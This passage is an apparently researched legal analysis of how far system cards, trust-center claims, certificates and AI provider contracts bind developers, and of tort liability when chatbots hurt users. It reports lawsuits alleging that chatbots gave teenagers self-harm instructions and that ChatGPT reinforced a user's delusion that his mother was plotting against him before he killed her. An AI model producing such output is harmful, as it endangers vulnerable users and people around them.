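No published experiment appears to have tested what readers understand from a system card. Researchers could copy the window study's design by showing one group of parents the whole example claim and another only its first sentence, then asking both how likely the model is to give self-harm instructions in a long conversation. If the two groups gave the same answers in a large enough sample, parents would be learning little from the second sentence.

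Research on related documents suggests that many people would read very little of the documentation. In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one practitioner wondered "how many people are going to read through all this in advance". Another thought a standard model card was excellent for an engineer but was not sure it gave clients what they needed. But some participants who tried a brief summary of an AI system's risks and benefits for *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) found it too simplistic, and a compliance expert complained that it did not fully explain some of its material.

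Even careful readers can't recover information that developers leave out. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026) interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about reading test reports, and examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Developers' own reports had the widest gaps.

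Buyers can also rarely check a developer's figure against someone else's. For 98.2% of the model-test pairs that Reuel and colleagues examined, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

A buyer can also misunderstand what an accurate score measures. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomized study in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The AI models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when researchers tested them alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using its usual resources. A hospital that bought a patient chatbot based on the 94.9% figure would expect far too much from it.

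### Questionnaires and certificates

Business customers rarely rely on a system card alone. Before buying software, a company often sends the seller a security questionnaire on topics such as encryption, access to data and plans for handling a breach. The seller may answer by pointing to the certifications on its trust center. This process suits software that stores customer data, but a buyer can complete it without asking how a chatbot behaves. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that a model card covers the model and not the system around it, so it may not fill this gap either.

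SOC 2 is a common certification in the software business, though strictly speaking it is an auditor's report. Promise Legal's *SOC 2 Compliance Roadmap for Startups (2025)* describes it as a security audit standard for service organizations. The auditor always examines security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period. An auditor could find no problems in any of these areas even if the company's chatbot gives self-harm instructions.

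ISO/IEC 42001 sounds closer to the school's concern because it is a standard for managing AI. It requires an organization to assess the risks of its AI systems, assign responsibility for them and keep improving its procedures. It does not set a maximum rate of harmful answers. The certificate's stated scope may also include only some of the company's products or activities.

A certificate is also a scoped claim, but a trust center can show it as a logo without listing the systems, dates and exclusions that define its scope. Evidence on how readers respond to such logos is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one study in which trust labels for AI increased users' trust and another that found no evidence of an increase. One proposed explanation is that labels affect trust most for systems people already find moderately trustworthy.

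The certificates themselves may also be unreliable. Allegations against Delve, a compliance firm, raised this concern in 2026, but they are not findings, and one firm's conduct would not show how common bad certificates are. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the whole market to the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, but it is also weak evidence because it is a press release from a company that sells compliance services.

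Buyers can partly protect themselves by asking for the full SOC 2 report. It names the auditor, describes the systems and dates covered, and lists any exceptions the auditor found. The school would still have to ask the developer whether anyone had tested long conversations.

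## Can a customer enforce what a system card or trust center says?

Suppose the school buys the chatbot, and a pupil gets self-harm instructions from it late in a long conversation. The school wants its money back, and perhaps compensation, because it had seen both the example claim and the broad claim before buying. In the United States, it would probably lose. A court could enforce the example claim as a statement of fact, but the pupil's conversation does not make that claim false. Most contracts for AI services also leave out the system card. Some business contracts may offer more protection, and consumers in Europe have stronger rights.

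### How a statement becomes a warranty

A warranty is a promise about a product that the buyer can enforce. Every US state except Louisiana has adopted, with some changes, Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that includes warranty rules for sales of goods. Under Section 2-313, as it appears in the New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample*, a seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods, describing them, or showing a sample or model (here meaning a specimen, such as a display sofa). Each of these counts only if it becomes "part of the basis of the bargain".

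According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*, a seller can create a warranty without intending to or using the word "warrant", but praise and opinions do not create one. The example claim clearly states a fact, as does the word "tested" in the broad claim.

Both claims offer less than they seem to. Goods breach an express warranty when they do not match the seller's statement, and the example claim describes 1,000 past tests. If the developer ran those tests and got that result, the product matches the statement, even if a pupil later gets self-harm instructions in reply to a first message. The school could argue that buyers read a test result as describing how the product normally behaves. A court might accept this for single messages, but the second sentence of the claim makes the argument very hard to sustain for long conversations.

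The school would have a better case if the claim were false. Suppose the model gives self-harm instructions in reply to 2% of pupils' single messages on the subject. Its chance of passing 1,000 independent tests would be about two in a billion (0.98^1000), so the developer must have misreported its tests, missed bad answers, tested much easier messages or sold a different version of the model. Misreporting would be a clear breach, but the school would need the developer's records to prove it.

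The broad claim is a promise about the developer's process, not about the test results or the model's safety. It would be false if the developer had released one of its models without safety tests, or perhaps after only an hour of testing.

Some states give consumers more protection. Under the Maine Legislature's *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample*, a merchant who describes consumer goods also affirms that they are fit for their ordinary purposes. In Maine, calling a product a "homework assistant" could therefore matter more than anything in its system card.

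### A golf trainer called "completely safe"

In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), the Supreme Court of California considered a seller's safety promise that had no stated limits. The product was the Golfing Gizmo, a golf ball on a cotton cord tied to an elastic cord between two pegs. Its box and instruction booklet carried the words "Completely Safe Ball Will Not Hit Player." Louise Hauter gave one to her 13-year-old son, Fred, for Christmas in 1966. The following July, Fred set it up according to the instructions and took a normal swing. His club apparently caught the cord, and the ball looped over the club and hit him on the temple, causing brain damage.

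The jury unanimously found for the manufacturer and the seller, but the trial judge overrode the verdict. The Supreme Court of California agreed with the judge that no reasonable view of the evidence supported the verdict. The court was unanimous in finding a breach of express warranty, though one justice thought the majority should have stopped there.

The companies argued that golf is dangerous and that the Gizmo was "completely safe" only when the player hit the ball squarely. No written text stated this limit, so they relied on a drawing of a golfer using the product correctly. The court replied that the Gizmo was for beginners, who rarely hit the ball squarely, and that the instructions covered hooks, slices and topped balls. The companies' reading would have made the promise nearly worthless to the people most likely to buy the product. The promise's meaning depended on what a consumer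 reasonably believed, whatever the companies had meant.

The court also treated "completely safe" as a fact about the product, but thought the catalogue's suggestion that buyers would soon be "challenging Jack Nicklaus" looked like puffery. It cited with approval a decision about tires that the seller had described as safe within stated limits. Stating a limit therefore narrows the factual claim a seller must stand behind, but does not turn it into an opinion.

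A comparable AI claim would be "This model will never give self-harm instructions." Neither of the invented claims is nearly that strong. The example claim also states its limit plainly, unlike the Gizmo's box. But suppose the developer wrote "safe for teenagers" on its trust center and later argued that it had meant teenagers who send a single message. That argument should fail as the Gizmo makers' did, because developers know that people have long conversations with chatbots, just as the Gizmo's makers knew that beginners mishit the ball.

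Fred had read the safety promise and testified that it impressed him, but many schools will never have opened the system card. Before the Code, California buyers had to prove that they relied on a seller's statement. The court described two views of the new rule, one that lets the seller avoid liability by proving that the buyer did not rely on the statement, and another that makes reliance irrelevant. It did not have to choose, because Fred would have won under either. It also noted that courts elsewhere had mostly kept requiring reliance. A school that never saw the example claim could therefore lose in one state and still have a case in another.

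### Implied warranties, disclaimers and limits on remedies

The law adds some warranties to a sale even if the seller promises nothing. The most important, the implied warranty of merchantability in section 2-314, requires goods to be fit for their ordinary purposes. The Gizmo also failed this test, because its ordinary users were beginners. Long conversations are an ordinary use of a chatbot, whether or not the developer has tested them, so the implied warranty could give the school more protection than the example claim does.

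However, sellers can remove implied warranties fairly easily. Under section 2-316, a written disclaimer of merchantability must use that word and be conspicuous, and phrases such as "as is" usually work too. Anthropic says in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) that it uses capital letters for its disclaimer "to make sure that you see it".

Express warranties are harder to disclaim. If a seller's warranty and its disclaimer cannot reasonably both be true, the disclaimer fails. Express warranties come from the terms the parties bargained over, so standard disclaimer wording should not override them, according to the drafters' first comment on section 2-313, reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*. If the example claim were part of the school's contract, an "as is" clause would not cancel it.

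The sentence "Longer conversations were not tested" limits the claim but is probably not a valid disclaimer. In *Hauter*, the court required a disclaimer to state clearly that the buyer bears a particular risk. This sentence discloses a gap in testing but does not state that the school must bear the consequences. The express warranty is unaffected, because the developer promised nothing about longer conversations. But without an "as is" clause elsewhere, the sentence would be a weak defense against the implied warranty.

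The bigger obstacle for the school is a clause under which the written contract is the whole agreement. Section 2-316 is subject to section 2-202, the Code's rule on outside evidence, which prevents either party from using earlier statements to add to a written contract that both intended to be complete. A developer with such a clause does not need to disclaim the example claim, because the claim never becomes part of the contract. The clause does not protect a developer that lied. In *Riverisland* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed evidence of fraud even where it contradicted a written contract.

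Section 2-719 lets a seller limit a winning buyer to a refund or repair. The seller may also exclude consequential damages, meaning further losses caused by the breach, unless the exclusion is unconscionable (extremely unfair). Courts presume that excluding damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, but they don't presume this for commercial losses. An exclusion might therefore fail against an injured teenager but succeed against a school claiming for wasted staff time.

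The teenager may have another problem, because the school was the buyer. Fred Hauter had not bought the Gizmo either, but California did not require a direct purchase for an express warranty, and he qualified for the implied warranty as a member of the buyer's family. A pupil would not qualify that way, and states differ on which non-buyers can sue. Injured people can also bring tort claims, which do not depend on a contract.

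### Is a hosted model "goods"?

All these rules cover sales of goods, which the Code defines as movable things. A hosted AI model stays on the developer's servers, and the customer pays for access to it. Courts have often treated packaged software as goods. A federal appeals court did so in *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), reasoning that a program becomes a movable thing once it is on a disk. Courts have been less willing to treat software as goods when the customer only uses it over the internet.

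When a deal combines goods and services, most courts ask which part predominates. Developers call their products "services" throughout their contracts, which helps them but does not settle the question. A school that buys a talking robot with a built-in model has a much better argument that it bought goods than one that buys logins to a website.

The Code also defines a sale as a transfer of ownership for a price. Free users pay nothing, and even paying customers get only a right of access. A free user would therefore have trouble using Article 2 even if a court accepted that software can be goods.

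If Article 2 does not apply, a court may still borrow its rules by analogy, but it is more likely to apply ordinary contract law. The school would then have no implied warranty of merchantability. It could enforce the example claim only if the claim were a term of its contract, which would depend on the contract's exact wording.

### What the contracts include

Consumers can enforce very little. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1, 2026, provide ChatGPT "as is" and disclaim all warranties, express and implied. They make up the entire agreement between OpenAI and the user, and they send most disputes to arbitration, a private process with no jury, unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating an account. The terms require users to comply with any "documentation, guidelines, or policies" that OpenAI makes available, but do not promise that ChatGPT will perform as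 the documentation describes.

Anthropic's consumer terms are similar, though they send disputes to the courts of San Francisco. They limit the agreement to the terms themselves and any others "expressly incorporated by reference". The contract includes the usage policy, which restricts what customers may do, but the terms do not mention system cards.

In the general terms that took effect in May 2024, Google promises to provide its services with "reasonable skill and care". It otherwise limits its commitments to those in its terms or required by law, so statements in a model card do not appear to count. Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026) found in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* that the terms of five providers, including all three of these companies, differ substantially in strictness.

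In the May 2025 version of its *Services Agreement* for businesses, OpenAI warrants that its services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation", which it defines as whatever documentation it gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available". A system card is public and documents the model. If it counts as Documentation, the whole-agreement clause does not exclude it, because a warranty inside the contract covers it. The "as is" clause does not cancel the warranty either, because that clause is subject to the warranty.

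A customer could add that courts often read ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it. OpenAI would reply that "documentation" in a software contract normally means manuals and technical instructions. The only other obligation in the contract that uses the defined term fits this reading, since it concerns usage limits described in an order form or the Documentation. OpenAI also names the other documents it wants to include in the contract. Its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), for example, opens by stating that it is part of the agreement. OpenAI seems somewhat more likely to win, but the definition is broad enough to give the customer a real argument.

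Even if the customer won that argument, most test results would give it little to enforce, because a service "conforms" to the example claim if the tests happened as described. Descriptions of features are more useful to the customer. If the sandbox around OpenAI's coding agent allowed network access by default, for instance, a business could point to a specific mismatch with the system card.

The warranty also applies only when the customer follows the agreement. A school must not let minors use the service without a parent's or guardian's consent, so missing consent forms could weaken its claim. Under the contract, the customer is solely responsible for deciding whether the model's answers suit the customer's purpose. If the school bought a preview version, OpenAI's *Service Terms* exclude all warranties.

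Business customers get firmer promises about security. OpenAI agrees to follow the security measures in a named document and to provide independent audit reports on request. If it breaks the security promise, the customer can claim consequential damages, which the contract excludes for most other breaches. So the school can hold OpenAI to its promises about protecting pupils' data more easily than to its published tests of what the chatbot tells pupils.

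Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* include "related Anthropic tools, documentation and services" in the definition of the services Anthropic provides. That makes documentation part of what the customer receives, but the definition is not a promise that the model will match it. Anthropic lists separate terms for organizations that teach children from kindergarten to twelfth grade, so schools should check those too.

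A customer who wins may not recover much, because the contracts cap what the developer has to pay. The table assumes a subscriber who has paid $20 a month for at least a year and a business that has spent $50,000 in the past 12 months.

| Customer | OpenAI's cap | Anthropic's cap |
|---|---|---|
| Free user | $100 | $100 |
| Subscriber | $240 | $120 |
| Business | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The subscriber's caps differ because OpenAI counts 12 months of payments and Anthropic counts six. The information about Anthropic's business cap comes from a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks terms of service. ConductAtlas also reports that OpenAI's January 2026 business terms keep the 12-month cap and mandatory arbitration. Customers should check whether the version they accepted also has the broad definition of "Documentation". OpenAI's 2025 business cap does not apply to gross negligence or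 willful misconduct, and all of these caps apply only as far as the law allows.

Arbitrators' decisions are usually private and do not bind later tribunals. If a business persuaded an arbitrator that a system card counts as documentation, other customers might never hear about it.

Large buyers can negotiate better terms. In a version of the contract for the US government, OpenAI kept the documentation warranty but removed the liability cap for fraud and for injury or death caused by its negligence. Disputes follow the government's procedures instead of private arbitration, and both sides must sign any material change. The standard contract lets OpenAI update its terms by giving notice, at least 30 days ahead for most changes it considers material.

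A school district with enough bargaining power could ask OpenAI to put a safety promise in the order form, which overrides the rest of the contract if the two conflict. The promise should include a maximum failure rate in conversations of a stated length, an agreed way of measuring it, and the right to leave with a refund if the model exceeds that rate. Copying the example claim into the form would gain the district little, because the claim describes only past tests.

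### Published policies as contracts

Customers whose contracts leave out the system card could argue that the card is itself a promise they accepted by using the product. US courts have disagreed about a similar argument for privacy policies, which companies also publish on their websites.

After the September 11 attacks, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research, despite a privacy policy on its website. Passengers sued for breach of contract. In 2004, a federal court in Minnesota dismissed the claim, finding that broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts. It also noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read the policy.

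A federal court in New York was more receptive the next year, when JetBlue's passengers sued over data the airline had passed to a defense contractor. The court was willing to assume at that early stage that passengers had relied on the policy, but it dismissed the contract claim because they had not shown any financial loss. A parent who pays nothing for a chatbot could have the same difficulty if the developer misreported a test but nobody was hurt.

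Facebook's users have had mixed results in trying to enforce its data policy as a contract. In 2019, a federal judge in San Francisco let a contract claim proceed over the sharing of users' data with outside companies, including Cambridge Analytica. The judge treated the data policy as part of the agreement that users had accepted. In 2020, a federal appeals court rejected a contract claim over Facebook's tracking of people who had logged out. The court found that the data policy in that case informed users but made no commitments to them, and that neither the policy nor Facebook's help pages were part of the contract. It let some of the users' other privacy claims continue.

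These decisions suggest that a customer needs a definite promise and a clear link between the published document and the contract. The example claim has neither, since it only reports a result. Safety frameworks look more like promises because they contain more statements about what the company will do, but developers usually reserve the right to change the frameworks. The broad claim would probably be too general to form a contract, like the statements in Northwest's policy.

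Companies can also state in their terms that a published document is not part of the contract. OpenAI's consumer terms call its privacy policy important but state that it "does not form part of these Terms". Developers could write the same about system cards, though the whole-agreement clause probably makes that unnecessary. Regulators do not need a contract, so the FTC can act against a deceptive published promise even when no customer could sue over it.

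### Consumers in the UK and the EU

A parent in London or Berlin who uses the same chatbot has a different contract. OpenAI promises in its *Europe Terms of Use* to provide its services with "reasonable skill and care" and accepts that consumers keep their legal rights. The terms have no "as is" clause, and the $100 cap applies only to business use. Consumers can sue in their local courts under their own country's law, but they may not understand what they have agreed to. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's position and raised new concerns about responsibility, liability and rights.

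Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a business tells a consumer about a service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. A British parent who chose the chatbot because of the example claim could therefore enforce it without arguing over whether the system card is part of the contract. But the Act also counts any qualification the business gave on the same occasion. A developer that publishes both sentences together therefore keeps the benefit of the second, but may lose it by advertising only the first and leaving the second on page 140 of a system card. The Act also stops businesses from using consumer contracts to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

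EU law gives the second sentence even less effect. Under the 2019 directive on digital content and services, a service must have the qualities consumers can reasonably expect, taking into account the company's public statements. A company can go below this standard only if it specifically tells the consumer which feature falls short, and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this when making the contract. A line in a system card would not meet that requirement, so if consumers can reasonably expect a chatbot not to give self-harm instructions in long conversations, the developer cannot avoid the standard by publishing that it never tested long conversations.

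The directive also covers many free services because, with some exceptions, it applies when consumers provide personal data instead of paying. The remedies are limited. A consumer can ask the company to fix the service. If that fails, they can end the contract or, if they paid, get a price reduction. Whether they can also claim damages depends on national law.

A school in Berlin would not get these protections, because it is not a consumer. Under OpenAI's May 2025 business contract, Irish law would govern its dispute, and the school would have the same documentation warranty and cap of 12 months' fees as a school in California.

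## Does careful wording limit liability when someone is hurt?

If the pupil is seriously injured by following the chatbot's instructions, they can sue the developer in tort, the law of wrongful harm, even without a contract. Careful wording protects the developer less here than it does against the school's contract claim. A disclaimer rarely defeats a claim for physical injury from a new product, and a warning does not excuse a design that the developer could reasonably have made safer. The injured person can even use a caveat as evidence that the developer knew about a danger. The main uncertainty in the United States is whether a chatbot counts as a product.

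### Four kinds of claim

US courts developed most of this law case by case, and it varies between states. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes it in books called Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. The most relevant is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998).

Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. California has two tests, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). The injured person can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way, or that the design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This liability is strict,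 so a company can lose even if it was careful. The Raines rely on what an ordinary customer would expect of ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal.

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. Under California law, manufacturers must warn of risks they knew about or that the best scientific knowledge of the time would have revealed. The injured person must also show that an adequate warning would have prevented the harm.

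Negligence concerns the company's conduct. In 1947, Learned Hand, a federal judge, expressed the test as a formula in which a company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm times its size. Suppose $1 million of testing and repairs would have cut the chance of a $10 million injury by 20 percentage points. That reduction is worth $2 million, so the company should have spent the money. Juries almost never have such figures, but they do compare the burden of a precaution with the danger.

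The fourth claim, misrepresentation by a seller, is the closest to express warranty. A seller who makes a false statement of material fact about a product can be liable for the resulting physical harm, even if the seller believed the statement. The Golfing Gizmo's makers lost on this ground too. Under the older *Restatement (Second)*, the injured person does not need to have read the statement, as long as the buyer relied on it and passed the product on. A pupil could therefore sue over a false system card that only the school had read, if the school chose the chatbot because of it.

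### Why "as is" does not bar most injury claims

OpenAI and Anthropic provide their consumer services "as is" and limit what free users can recover to $100. Neither clause would defeat most product injury claims under Section 18 of the *Restatement (Third)*, which provides that disclaimers, limits on remedies and waivers by buyers do not bar or reduce a valid claim against the seller of a new product for harm to persons. The drafters presumed that ordinary consumers lack the information and bargaining power to make a fair deal about their own injuries. Courts had reached similar results decades earlier. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), which involved a new car that crashed, the Supreme Court of California held that the dealer's contractual limits on its warranty did not matter to a strict liability claim.

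The rule covers injuries but not the school's wasted staff time. Its drafters left open whether well-informed groups with real bargaining power could trade away some of their rights. The rule also applies only to products. If a chatbot is a service, a court may enforce a user's agreement not to sue for ordinary negligence, although California courts refuse to enforce such agreements for gross negligence or where they affect the public interest. Whether the chatbot is a product or a service, the terms do not bind a bystander, because a bystander never accepted them.

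OpenAI has nevertheless used its terms in an injury case. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it cited the clause limiting its liability, its ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm, and its ban on use by minors without a parent's consent. If section 18 applies, the liability clause should fail. The two bans could still support an argument that Adam Raine misused the product. But makers generally have to design for misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI's system cards, which report tests on self-harm requests, are good evidence that it expected such requests.

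### Is a chatbot a product?

The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, plus things such as electricity that people buy and use in a similar way, and it excludes services. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas and words as products, so a reader who follows bad advice in a book normally cannot bring a product claim against the publisher. A chatbot is hard to classify because it is software, but the harm comes from its words.

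*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the best-known ruling on this question. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. *Is Your AI a "Guilty Party" in Civil and Criminal Cases?* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes how Conway compared earlier decisions. In a case about a stabbing, a Connecticut court had found that the video game *Mortal Kombat* was not a product, because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. A Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone, because that claim concerned a defect in the app. Conway treated Character.AI as a product, like the Lyft app, "so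 far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

The distinction between design and expression is easier to apply to some features than others. A missing age check or a memory that stores intimate details is clearly part of the design. An answer that gives instructions for self-harm is text, but the model may produce it because the developer trained it badly or left out a filter. Plaintiffs will describe such an answer as the result of a design choice and developers will call it expression, and both descriptions are reasonable.

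The ruling is also a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Conway decided only that the case could proceed on the facts Garcia alleged, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The law professor Eric Goldman, a critic of such lawsuits, warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) that early wins like this one could give plaintiffs "false hope". Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) treats the product issue as open.

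California courts have not resolved whether ChatGPT is a product. In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to handle twelve lawsuits against OpenAI together, including the Raines' case, under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused any challenges to the complaints until the court system assigned a judge to the whole group, which delayed a ruling on that question.

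The official name of the group of cases does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In *Joshi v. OpenAI*, a federal case in Florida, the widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University argues that ChatGPT is a product, citing OpenAI's own descriptions of it as one. So a developer's wording can matter even before anyone considers whether the chatbot was safe.

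Court decisions about social media could support either side on whether chatbots are products. In 2023, a California court called Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" and dismissed a negligent design claim. That same year, a federal court in California asked whether each disputed feature resembled a product, rather than classifying whole platforms. If judges use the second approach for ChatGPT, they might apply product liability law to its parental controls but not to the content of its answers.

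The number of lawsuits has kept growing, and no published ruling from the second half of 2026 appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen new complaints on October 13 and 14, 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. Four of the private plaintiffs sued in San Francisco and were likely to join the coordinated cases.

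Injured people who lose that argument can still sue for negligence, which covers services as well. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. A negligence claim against an AI developer is harder to win than a strict liability claim, since the plaintiff has to prove carelessness. It also makes the developer's testing central to the case.

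### Warnings and safer designs

If a court does treat the chatbot as a product, the pupil could win even if the developer had warned everyone about long conversations. According to the Restatement's commentary, a company that could reasonably make a product safe should not rely on a warning instead.

The Supreme Court of Texas applied this principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, put a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim, and it exploded. A label on the tire warned against doing this and pictured a worker thrown into the air. Martinez still won, because there was evidence that competitors already used a stronger design that would have prevented the explosion. The label was accurate, specific and attached to the product, and a caveat on page 140 of a system card is a weaker warning than that.

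Plaintiffs in chatbot cases would therefore look for a safer design, which could include ending a dangerous conversation, alerting a person or checking users' ages. Developers may reply that nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular design choice. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers cannot explain in any detail why a generative model produces one answer and not another. This defense is weaker than it seems because a plaintiff who wants an extra filter around the model only has to show that the filter would probably have stopped the answer at a reasonable cost, without explaining how the model works internally.

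Developers' own documents may provide evidence that a much safer design was feasible. GPT-5's score on difficult mental health prompts, for example, more than tripled between its August and October 2025 versions, and a person harmed by the earlier version could cite that improvement. OpenAI could answer that the later version depended on research that did not exist in August, or that it performed worse in other ways. California courts allow evidence of later improvements in strict liability cases, while federal courts usually exclude it unless the company disputes that the improvement was feasible.

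### Promotion that cancels a warning

A company can also weaken an adequate warning with its own advertising. The classic cases concern Chloromycetin, an antibiotic that sometimes caused a fatal blood disorder. Its maker, Parke-Davis, printed warnings that met the federal regulator's requirements, but promoted the drug heavily to doctors through advertisements and sales visits. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), the Supreme Court of California upheld a finding that the company was negligent in a patient's death, because the jury could reasonably conclude that the sales campaign had led her doctor to disregard the printed warnings.

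Doctors have medical training and reason to read a drug's warnings. If promotion can make them careless about those warnings, it can probably do the same to parents who see a reassuring advertisement and never open a system card. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI reproduces posts aimed at parents that present ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, and objects that other advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Florida uses these allegations mainly to argue deception, but an injured teenager could use them to argue that OpenAI had diluted its warnings. The broad claim, "Our models are rigorously tested for safety", could similarly dilute the example claim's second sentence.

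*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a modern jury may treat a scoped warning for an automated product. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for his phone, drove through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the road.

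In its manual, Tesla told drivers to pay attention and keep their hands on the wheel. It also described Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, as intended for controlled-access highways, which this road was not. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla could have blocked the system on other roads, and that the name "Autopilot" and the company's public statements led drivers to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and admitted he had not been watching the road.

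In August 2025, the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

The warnings probably helped Tesla place most of the fault on McGee, but they did not prevent a verdict against the company, which could have enforced the limit in software. An AI developer can often enforce its limits too. If it has not tested conversations longer than 50 turns, it can end them at 50, at least for children. A court might ask why it published the limit but let everyone exceed it.

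Chatbot cases differ from Tesla's, where the safety problem involved a car moving at speed and McGee was a paying customer with a manual. A chatbot developer can also argue that cutting off a distressed teenager would itself be dangerous. That argument has some force, but the developer could hand the conversation to a person instead.

### Who sees the caveat?

A warning works only if it reaches someone who can act on it, which for children's products may be a parent. Garcia alleged that if she had known the dangers of Character.AI, she would have kept her son from using it and sought more help. Conway found this sufficient for the failure-to-warn claim to continue. Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up, but a parent would not learn from it that a child may become dependent on a character.

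A developer might argue that it warned the school, which should have told the pupils. California accepts a version of this defense, which its Supreme Court explained in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case. The supplier must show that it adequately warned the intermediary, or knew that the intermediary already understood the danger, and that it actually and reasonably relied on the intermediary to pass the warning on. Emailing the school's administrator a notice to show pupils might satisfy this test, but publishing a 200-page document and hoping that a teacher finds one sentence in it probably would not.

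The defense could matter more when a developer sells its model to another software company. A company that builds a companionship app has engineers who can read a system card, and it knows that its users will have long conversations. If the card clearly warned against that use, a jury might assign the app company much of the blame. The model's developer might still be liable. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a defective component, based on allegations that it had contributed technology and helped integrate its models into the app.

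Bystanders have no chance to read a product's warnings. California has allowed them to bring strict liability claims since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). The court reasoned that they need more protection than buyers because they cannot inspect the product or choose another. Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old in Connecticut, was a bystander to her son's use of ChatGPT. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was plotting against him. A warning on his screen could have helped her only by changing what he did. For someone with delusions, a safer design seems much more likely to prevent harm than a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

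### Caveats as evidence of knowledge

A developer that writes "the model may do X" creates evidence that it knew about X. US courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it, so a plaintiff can easily use a system card to show that the developer knew. Knowledge matters to failure-to-warn and negligence claims, and it can increase damages. Rinkerman lists cases in which courts have awarded punitive damages because the company knew of a danger and failed to warn, or knew of an increased risk and failed to study it adequately.

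Florida's complaint uses one of OpenAI's own caveats as evidence that the company knew of a risk. Paragraph 161 alleges that OpenAI has known since at least 2023 that, when given unsafe input, its model may produce undesirable content "such as giving advice on committing crimes". The words come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Florida concludes that OpenAI has known for years that ChatGPT advises people on how best to commit dangerous acts.

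Florida's complaint joins parts of two sentences from OpenAI's report. Its quotation begins "As with prior GPT models", followed by an ellipsis and then the passage about unsafe input. In the report, those opening words belong to an earlier sentence explaining that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with human feedback, as it had trained previous models. The passage about unsafe input describes problems that could remain after this training. The shortened quotation makes OpenAI appear to say that earlier models also gave criminal advice, and it leaves out the training meant to prevent this. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

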